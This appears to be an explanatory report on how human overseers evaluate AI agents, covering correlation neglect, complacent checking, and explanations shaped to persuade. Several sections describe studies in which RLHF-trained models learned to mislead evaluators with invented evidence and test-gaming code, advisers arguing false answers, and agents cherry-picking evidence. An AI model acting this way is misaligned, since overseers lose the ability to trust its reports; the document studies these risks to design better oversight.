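People had become better at the task by the last round, when unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. The evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and the fullest display, which showed everything the AI had produced, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

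The last round also casts doubt on how much of the earlier gain came from the evidence. When Jain and colleagues ran unaided and evidence groups at the same time, the difference was only 0.2 points. The earlier comparison set 89.3% from the first round against 91.3% from a group open to people who had already taken part, and they acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the higher figure.

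### Counting the same evidence twice

People can lose value by treating two signals as independent when both rest on the same evidence. In the release example, an alarm from a quick log review raises the chance of a flaw from 6% to 9.6%, just below the 10% threshold for holding the agent. Suppose a monitoring tool then reads the same log and raises an alarm for the same reason. An ideal decision-maker would ignore the second alarm. An overseer who takes it as fresh evidence would put the chance at 15% and hold the agent. If the tool always repeats the review's result, this overseer holds every agent that the review flags, which is worth −0.12 points, the same as the company policy of holding after any alarm. The tool would have been worth zero to someone who recognised the repetition.

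This mistake is called correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when it makes AI help harmful. The benefit a person obtains equals the value the AI's information would add if used perfectly, minus a penalty for using it badly. In the paper's main model, a person and an AI both estimate a quantity from a common pool of evidence. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person treats the two estimates as independent, the expected squared error is

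$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\,\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

Here *T* is the sum of three precisions (a precision is one divided by the variance): *τ₀* for what the person knew beforehand, *τ_H* for the person's evidence and *τ_A* for the AI's evidence. The error would be 1/*T* if the sources were independent, and the bracket shows how much their overlap increases it.

Suppose all three precisions are 1. The person's expected error without the AI is then 0.5.

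| Overlap | Error with ideal use of the AI | Error with correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.385 | 0.389 |
| 80% | 0.474 | 0.511 |

With 80% overlap, the person does worse with the AI than alone. They have slightly more evidence than before but think they have much more, so they give too little weight to what they knew beforehand.

In this model, if the overlap is below one half, AI help reduces the error however weak the AI is. Above one half, the AI does harm unless its precision exceeds

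$$(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$$

which is 1.2 in the example with 80% overlap. With these precisions for the person, once the overlap passes 75%, the pair can never beat both of its members. By the time the AI is good enough to help, it is better to use the AI alone.

That is consistent with the losses in the meta-analysis when the AI was the better of the two, but it doesn't show that correlation neglect caused them. The paper doesn't measure any real overlap, and its exact thresholds assume normal distributions and squared error. It recommends training AI systems to predict what people miss. A simpler precaution is to list the records used for each risk score beside it, so an overseer can see when two alarms come from the same log entry.

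### Saving effort when checking seems not to pay

Overseers also lose value by checking too little. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. The users said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some chose to check less, while others noticed they were doing so only after something went wrong. One user started paying attention again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

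Checking less after repeated success can be sensible. A check is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault, times the chance of catching it, times the harm avoided, outweighs the effort. Doctors who override alerts that are rarely right may be making a similar judgement. But people estimate the chance of a fault from the faults they notice, and they count the ones they miss as successes.

The same researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people, whose overconfidence the first section describes. Each person did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning one that passed the supplied checks. They traced how far people got in 71 of these tasks.

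| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

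Saving effort is only part of the explanation, because people did some extra checking in nearly every task, but often their check couldn't have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Skill therefore mattered too. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and advanced programmers 57%.

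Some evidence suggests that attention fades quickly after a success. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, though only six people were in that group. The tasks were also short exercises in which mistakes harmed nobody, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

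Suppose that 5% of an agent's code changes have a silent defect and a reviewer notices 39% of these defects, as in the experiment. The reviewer sees about two defects in every hundred changes and may conclude that there are only two. That count is a fair measure of what the present checks achieve, but it leaves out the three defects they missed. A reviewer who believes there are only two would think a check that could catch four of the five was hardly worth the effort.

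Better incentives may not be enough to stop people from over-relying on AI. Jain and colleagues offered some fact-checkers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. *Beyond the Black Box*, a theoretical model of a decision-maker with limited attention, predicts that detailed explanations reduce over-reliance but make people reject more good advice. Such explanations can also require more effort when a person is short of time, has a complex task and doubts the AI.

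### Adjusting a value for actual use

To estimate what a check will be worth in practice, an overseer can replace the ideal response with the responses people actually make. Let *r(a | y, s)* be the measured share of cases in which people take action *a* after result *y* when the true state is *s*. Then

$$V_{\text{actual}} = \sum_{s,y} p(s,y) \sum_a r(a\mid y,s)\,u(a,s) \;-\; B_{\text{without}}$$

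where *p(s, y)* is the probability of that state and result together, and *B*<sub>without</sub> is the average payoff the same people get without the check. This is the behavioural value from the earlier section on measurement, but separating the response rates lets the overseer recalculate it if flaws become more common or more harmful. NASA's designers, who wanted to predict how trainees would respond to a display, had to guess at such rates.

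In the release example, the test suite is worth 3.38 points to someone who always responds correctly to its results. Suppose instead that release managers hold the agent after 60% of alarms and 5% of clear results, and that without the suite they would release every agent. In the table, the time needed to run the suite again is valued at 2 points.

| Response to the suite | Value (points) | Net value |
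|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.38 | 1.38 |
| Hold after 60% of alarms and 5% of clear results | 1.66 | −0.34 |
| The same rates, but after an alarm hold 80% of flawed agents and 50% of sound ones | 2.62 | 0.62 |

In the second row, the managers ignore alarms regardless of whether the agent is flawed, and the suite is no longer worth running. In the third row, they ignore about as many alarms, but they use information the suite lacks to identify sound agents. A company can't distinguish these cases from the overall hold rate, so it should record responses separately for flawed and sound agents.

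A check's low value may be a reason to change how managers respond to its results instead of dropping it. If managers held every agent after an alarm and released every agent after a clear result, the suite would again be worth 3.38 points. The same rule gave a single quick log review a negative value, so the rule makes sense only for a check that is accurate enough.

Measured rates can also show where help would be most useful. In the coding experiment, people fixed 26 of the 35 defects for which they had evidence that revealed the defect. If a tool had produced such evidence in every task and people had used it equally well, they would have fixed about 74% of all defects. If people had instead fixed every defect for which they already had the evidence, they would have fixed 52%. Helping people find the right test therefore looks more useful than helping them understand the evidence and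 fix the code, although the 74% estimate is too high if the defects people missed were also harder to understand.

These rates have to come from cases where the company knows or can find out the truth, such as past agents it has investigated or agents with planted flaws. Measuring a hold rate near 60% to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 92 alarms. A company that releases a few agents a year won't have that many, so it should check whether its conclusion holds across a wide range of rates. Managers who know they are in a test may also respond more carefully than usual. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical framework for comparing people with AI help against people alone and AI alone, using experiments or existing records.

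The rates also go out of date. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026) write that catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. A new model can change how detectable the errors are, and practice can change how capable the overseer is. A company should therefore measure the rates again after a major update to the model or the display, and as its reviewers gain experience.

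Each new measurement needs a new unaided group. In the last round of the fact-checking study, workers with the fullest display were right on 70.0% of the difficult sentences, while the new unaided group scored 74.1%, which showed that the display was doing harm. Compared with the old unaided figure of 67.3%, the display would have seemed to help.

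## Explanations shaped to persuade

In the earlier sections, the display's designer wanted the overseer to decide well. But a product team that has promised customers a launch date wants the overseer to release the agent, and an AI system may have learned to write whatever explanations reviewers accept. Persuasion means choosing what to say to influence what the listener does, rather than to help them decide well, so it can change many decisions without improving them.

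### A sender who wants a release

Guo and Spiess credit Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) with the standard model, Bayesian persuasion. A sender commits to a rule for what to report in each state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes whichever action is best for the receiver. The model therefore gives the most that persuasion could achieve against a decision-maker who makes no mistakes.

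Suppose the coding agent belongs to a new and less reliable family, so that the chance of a serious flaw is 30%, not 6%. The payoffs are the same as before, so releasing the agent has an expected payoff of 7 − 27, or −20 points, and the overseer would hold it. The product team knows which agents are flawed and wants the overseer to release them all. If it reported the truth, the overseer would release 70% of them. The team can do better by calling some flawed agents safe too, as long as the chance of a flaw among the agents it calls safe is no higher than the 10% action threshold. If *q* is the share of flawed agents that it calls safe, then

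$$\frac{0.3\,q}{0.7 + 0.3\,q} \le 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \le \frac{7}{27} \approx 26\%$$

In 1,000 such agents, the team's best rule produces these reports:

| Report | Sound | Flawed | Chance of a flaw after this report | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 700 | 78 | 10% | Release |
| Unsafe | 0 | 222 | 100% | Hold |

The overseer now releases 78% of the agents. The sound ones gain 7,000 points and the flawed ones lose about 7,000, so the overseer gains nothing on average compared with holding every agent. Full disclosure would be worth 7 points per agent. (At exactly 10% the overseer is indifferent, and the model assumes a release. If the team called only 25% of flawed agents safe, releasing would be slightly better than holding.)

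A signal must be able to change the action to have decision value, as the first section showed, but changing the action isn't enough. The team's report changes it 78% of the time and still has no decision value. A company that rated explanations by how many decisions they changed would prefer this report to full disclosure, which changes the action only 70% of the time.

The team could mislead the overseer without lying about any single agent, by choosing a lenient test that passes every sound agent and 26% of flawed ones and then publishing each result honestly. When the overseer would release an agent without any report, as at the original 6% chance of a flaw, the team would do best to say nothing. The overseer would then miss the 5.4 points that full disclosure is worth.

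Real overseers can do worse than break even. If an overseer believes every "safe" label and the team labels every agent safe, the overseer releases them all and loses 20 points on each.

### Persuasion that nobody intended

Selecting explanations by how likely they are to win approval can have the same effect as a scheming sender. Suppose one explanation in favour of release convinces a reviewer 60% of the time if the agent is sound and 20% of the time if it is flawed. A convinced reviewer then has fairly good evidence that the agent is sound, because a sound agent is three times as likely to produce that result. Now suppose a program drafts ten explanations and shows the one most likely to convince. If the drafts succeed or fail independently and the program can predict which will succeed, it will convince the reviewer about 89% of the time for a flawed agent and nearly always for a sound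 one. The reviewer is now only 1.1 times as likely to be convinced when the agent is sound, so being convinced is almost no evidence of soundness.

Language models can write plausible cases for wrong answers. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), online workers rated how convincing the second-best answer to a question was, before and after reading GPT-4's explanation of it. The explanations made the answers significantly more convincing, even when the answers were wrong. The workers also rated the explanations as fluent and factually correct.

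Training can do what the program with ten drafts does, on a much larger scale. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people tend to overlook certain errors, training rewards outputs with those errors as much as correct ones.

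*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with real evaluators. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

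The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model on people's general preferences between chatbot replies and another on people's ratings of arguments about such passages. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts did with each other (0.63).

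| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only the cases the model got wrong both before and after training, so its results aren't a side effect of the model getting different questions wrong. The evaluators also put in at least as much effort the second time. They used all three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

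Training had changed the models' outputs in ways that suited how evaluators checked them. The models' arguments contradicted themselves less often and made invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

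Wen and colleagues then trained models on true correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less than under the other rewards. The likely cause is therefore the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself. But the question-answering model now had no reward for explaining itself well, and its unconvincing explanations left evaluators unsure. A company also needs to know the correct answers to train on them, and it usually needs overseers for tasks where it doesn't know them. Training on complementary value, as ComplLLM does, at least rewards the explanation for improving a decision.

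Both models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had only minutes, so the size of these effects may differ for current systems or for reviewers who take more time. But the mechanism requires only that reviewers make predictable mistakes and that training rewards their approval.

### Explanations for rejecting an idea

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested written explanations on a real screening task. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations, in 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only an AI's recommendation, and others also saw a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject an idea. Adding the rationale increased compliance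 further but did not improve decisions. Evaluators complied more when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

Later accounts of the experiment give more detail about the errors, which the researchers measured against the verdicts of a panel of four experts. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a software company's summary, the rationales reduced false positives (ideas that evaluators advanced but the experts would have rejected) and substantially increased false negatives (ideas that evaluators rejected but the experts would have advanced). Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers' view that the rationales worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

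The 2025 abstract reports that both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone, but the version Wright quotes reports this only for the group given a recommendation without a rationale. The accounts agree that the rationale increased compliance without improving decision quality. Measuring only overall agreement with the AI would have missed this problem, because Okoone reports agreement of roughly 75% in both AI groups, compared with 54% for people working alone.

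Whether such a shift does harm depends on the payoffs. In the release example, a flawed release loses nine times as much as a needless hold, so an explanation that prevents one flawed release is still worthwhile if it causes up to eight needless holds. In early-stage screening, wrongly rejecting an idea may be the worse error, since later rounds can catch a weak idea but nobody looks again at a rejected one. The experts' verdicts are also only opinions about which ideas deserve to advance, and an unconventional idea they liked might still have failed.

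### Advisers who are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied whether people learn to discount bad advice. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed to say false things. For each student, the adviser was either always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

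| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. So students learned from the adviser's record, but four errors in a row weren't enough to make them ignore its advice. Students with the always-wrong adviser rated it as often incorrect but still followed it more often than not.

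On the fifth question, average confidence rose from 21% to 76% while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Accuracy stayed flat partly because of the design: the adviser was right about half the time, so anyone who obeyed it would have ended up near 50%. The adviser succeeded 82% of the time with false claims and 76% with true ones, which is not a significant difference. A discerning student would have accepted the true claims and resisted the false ones.

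Summing up four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that learning depended on feedback. With feedback, people followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, so helpful advisers had no advantage. An overseer who learns months later how a released agent behaved is closer to the group without feedback. In another of the experiments, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% compared with 65%), and across the conversations flattery was the tactic most associated with success.

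These rates are probably near the upper end of what persuasion can do. The researchers picked questions that most people find confusing, and in the first experiment the student was close to guessing on the last question. A reviewer with relevant expertise and a log to consult should be harder to persuade. True claims did have an advantage when people were already very confident in their answers.

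Other evidence also suggests that an explanation's persuasiveness is a poor sign that it is correct. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 589 people in which AI-written deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

### When hiding the reasons persuades more

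Explanations can also make people follow an AI *less*. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why an AI and a person might disagree. The AI may have noticed something the person missed (an attention difference), or both may have seen the same facts and weighed them differently (a comprehension difference). People defer to the AI more readily in the first case, because they can admit they overlooked a fact without accepting that the AI has better judgement.

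Suppose a reviewer rejects any code change that is more likely than not to be faulty. The reviewer thinks a change is sound, but the AI says it is faulty. If the AI noticed a line that the reviewer missed, the reviewer would put the chance of a fault at 80%. If the AI only weighed the same lines differently, the reviewer would put it at 40%. An AI that shows its reasons therefore persuades the reviewer to reject the change only in the first case. If the AI hides its reasons and the reviewer thinks the two cases are equally likely, the reviewer puts the chance of a fault at 60% and rejects the change in both cases.

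| | AI's advice followed | Reviewer's decision correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons shown | 50% | 70% |
| Reasons hidden | 100% | 60% |

Hiding the reasons for a recommendation doubles compliance and makes the decisions worse. Hiding them can never help, on average, an ideal decision-maker who cares only about being right, because the recommendation alone contains no information beyond what is in the reasons behind it.

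Li and colleagues show that the result can reverse when reviewers also care about their reputations. Skilled reviewers sometimes have good grounds to overrule the AI. Less skilled reviewers may copy them to look skilled, and so reject good advice. If the AI hides its reasons, even skilled reviewers defer more often, so deferring no longer makes a reviewer look unskilled, and decisions can improve. In the model, reviewers may also investigate more when the AI hides its reasons, because they can't easily settle the disagreement using the facts it cites.

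This result is theoretical. In Li and colleagues' model, a less drastic option is to keep private whether a reviewer deferred to the AI. A company could then show reviewers the reasons without giving them an incentive to look independent, but it would have to judge reviewers by their outcomes rather than by how often they overrule the AI.

### Why a persuasiveness score is not enough

Choosing a model that scores low on persuasion may not avoid the problem, because models rank differently on different tests. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests of persuasion on the same fifteen language models. The tests ranged from persuading a simulated person to eat less meat to talking another model into donating money to a con artist. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1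 came first on two and last on another.

Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between their rankings of models was only 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The disagreement seems to come more from the tasks than from the scoring. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but tests of manipulation did not agree with them or with each other. Refusals lowered the agreement by about a quarter, because a model that declines to manipulate scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails.

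A low score may therefore mean that a model can't persuade or that it won't on that task. In either case, the score doesn't show how the model's explanations affect a reviewer deciding on a code change, so the company has to test that effect directly.

### Scoring decisions against known outcomes

The most direct method is the randomised trial described earlier, with decisions scored by their payoffs. The product team's report would score zero on this test, despite changing 78% of decisions.

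To have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, a company needs about 1,250 independent decisions in each group. Outcomes can also be slow to arrive, or unknown if the agent was held. Expert verdicts are quicker, but if the experts read the same explanation first, it may persuade them too. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models can be misled in the same way as their evaluators.

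Explanations that only persuade people to agree with the AI can also produce a good average score if the AI is usually right. This may have happened when highlighted words helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews.

### Comparing right and wrong advice

To detect this, a company can measure separately how much the explanation raises acceptance when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the AI recommends releasing an agent. Let *c* be the share of such recommendations that are right, and let *g* and *w* be the increases in acceptance when the AI is right and wrong. With the usual gain *B* (10 points) and harm *H* (90 points), the explanation is worth

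$$c\,g\,B - (1-c)\,w\,H$$

| Change in acceptance (percentage points) | Value if the AI is right 95% of the time | Value if it is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| +10 when right, +10 when wrong | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| +10 when right, no change when wrong | +0.95 | +0.85 |
| +10 when right, −10 when wrong | +1.40 | +2.20 |

The explanation in the first row only persuades. It helps if the AI is right more than 90% of the time, but the company could get the same benefit by telling reviewers to follow the AI more often. If the AI got worse, the explanation would do harm, and reviewers would have no warning. The explanation in the last row helps reviewers tell good advice from bad, and it is worth more with the weaker AI because there are more errors to catch. In the fact-checking experiment in the last section, the AI's reasoning and verdicts had the persuasive pattern, while the evidence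 alone did not.

This comparison is hard to run because wrong recommendations are scarce. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a company needs about 2,000 recommendations to collect 100 wrong ones. The company could add extra wrong cases, but reviewers who see many errors become suspicious and stop behaving as they normally would. The comparison can also mislead if acceptance was already very high. If reviewers already accept 97% of right recommendations, an explanation can raise that rate by at most 3 points, so a useful explanation may seem to affect only the acceptance of wrong ones.

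### Planting known flaws

To get wrong cases without the wait, engineers can plant a known fault in some of the agent's work. The company then records how often reviewers catch the fault with and without the explanation. It can tell reviewers soon afterwards whether they were right, which gives them the feedback that people in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed. Some of the planted changes should be odd but harmless, so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything.

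Planting faults takes time, because engineers have to invent believable ones and reviewers have to examine artificial work. Somebody also has to make sure that no planted fault reaches a customer. Realistic explanations are difficult to get as well. If engineers insert the fault after the agent has written its summary, the summary doesn't defend the fault. If they instruct the agent to defend it, the agent may argue differently from one that has learned through training to win approval.

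Wen and colleagues found a large gap of this kind when they adapted a method that uses a model's internal activations to detect bad programs. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead evaluators through ordinary training. Human reviewers who catch planted faults could also miss natural ones, though this experiment tested a detector, not people.

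### Letting someone else choose the evidence

Checking each statement for accuracy won't reveal whether an explanation was written to persuade. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote explanations to steer people towards more sustainable coffee and hotels, for example by mentioning what other customers do. The researchers checked that each sustainability claim had factual support, but an explanation could pass that check and still steer people as intended. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that someone whose aims differ from the viewer's can deceive with a display of only true facts, mainly by leaving out the most relevant ones.

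Suppose flawed agents mishandle 20% of tasks and sound ones 1%, and the chance that this agent is flawed is again 30%. An overseer sees ten tasks that the agent completed correctly. If somebody drew the tasks at random, a flawed agent would get all ten right only 11% of the time, so the chance of a flaw falls to 4.8% and the overseer should release the agent. If the agent picked the ten itself from hundreds of tasks, a flawed agent could have found ten successes as easily as a sound one, so the chance of a flaw is still 30%. An overseer who ignores how the tasks were chosen, like the naive readers in the section on displays, will release an agent whose expected payoff is −20 points.

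A company can test whether explanations are shaped to persuade by showing some reviewers evidence selected by the system being explained, and others evidence selected by an outsider from the same records. If the first group is more willing to release agents but no better at distinguishing sound agents from flawed ones, the system's selection is persuading them.

The outsider needs access to the records and time to read them, and may not know where to look. The coding agent could point to the one log entry that matters, while checking ten random tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1% of all tasks. The outsider may also want the release to go ahead, or may be another AI model with the same blind spots. A reasonable compromise is to let the system nominate some items, have someone else add others, and label who chose each one.

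Independent evidence can also improve what the sender reports. Suppose the overseer in the product team example can run the original test suite on any agent at no cost, and the team knows this before it fixes its rule. If the team still called 26% of flawed agents safe, the overseer would run the suite on every agent called safe and release only those that passed, about 65% of the total. The team does better if the overseer trusts "safe" enough to release an agent even when the suite raises an alarm, which requires that at most 1.4% of the agents called safe be flawed. The team therefore calls every sound agent safe and only about 3% of flawed ones, and the overseer releases 71% of the total.

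The overseer now gains about 6.1 of the 7 points that full disclosure would provide. The suite alone would be worth 0.9 points at this chance of a flaw, and the team's original report was worth nothing. Under the new rule, no result from the suite would change the overseer's decision, but the team reports more honestly because the overseer could run it. A check that never changes the overseer's decision can be valuable if it changes what other people choose to report. This benefit disappears if the team can adjust flawed agents until they pass the suite.
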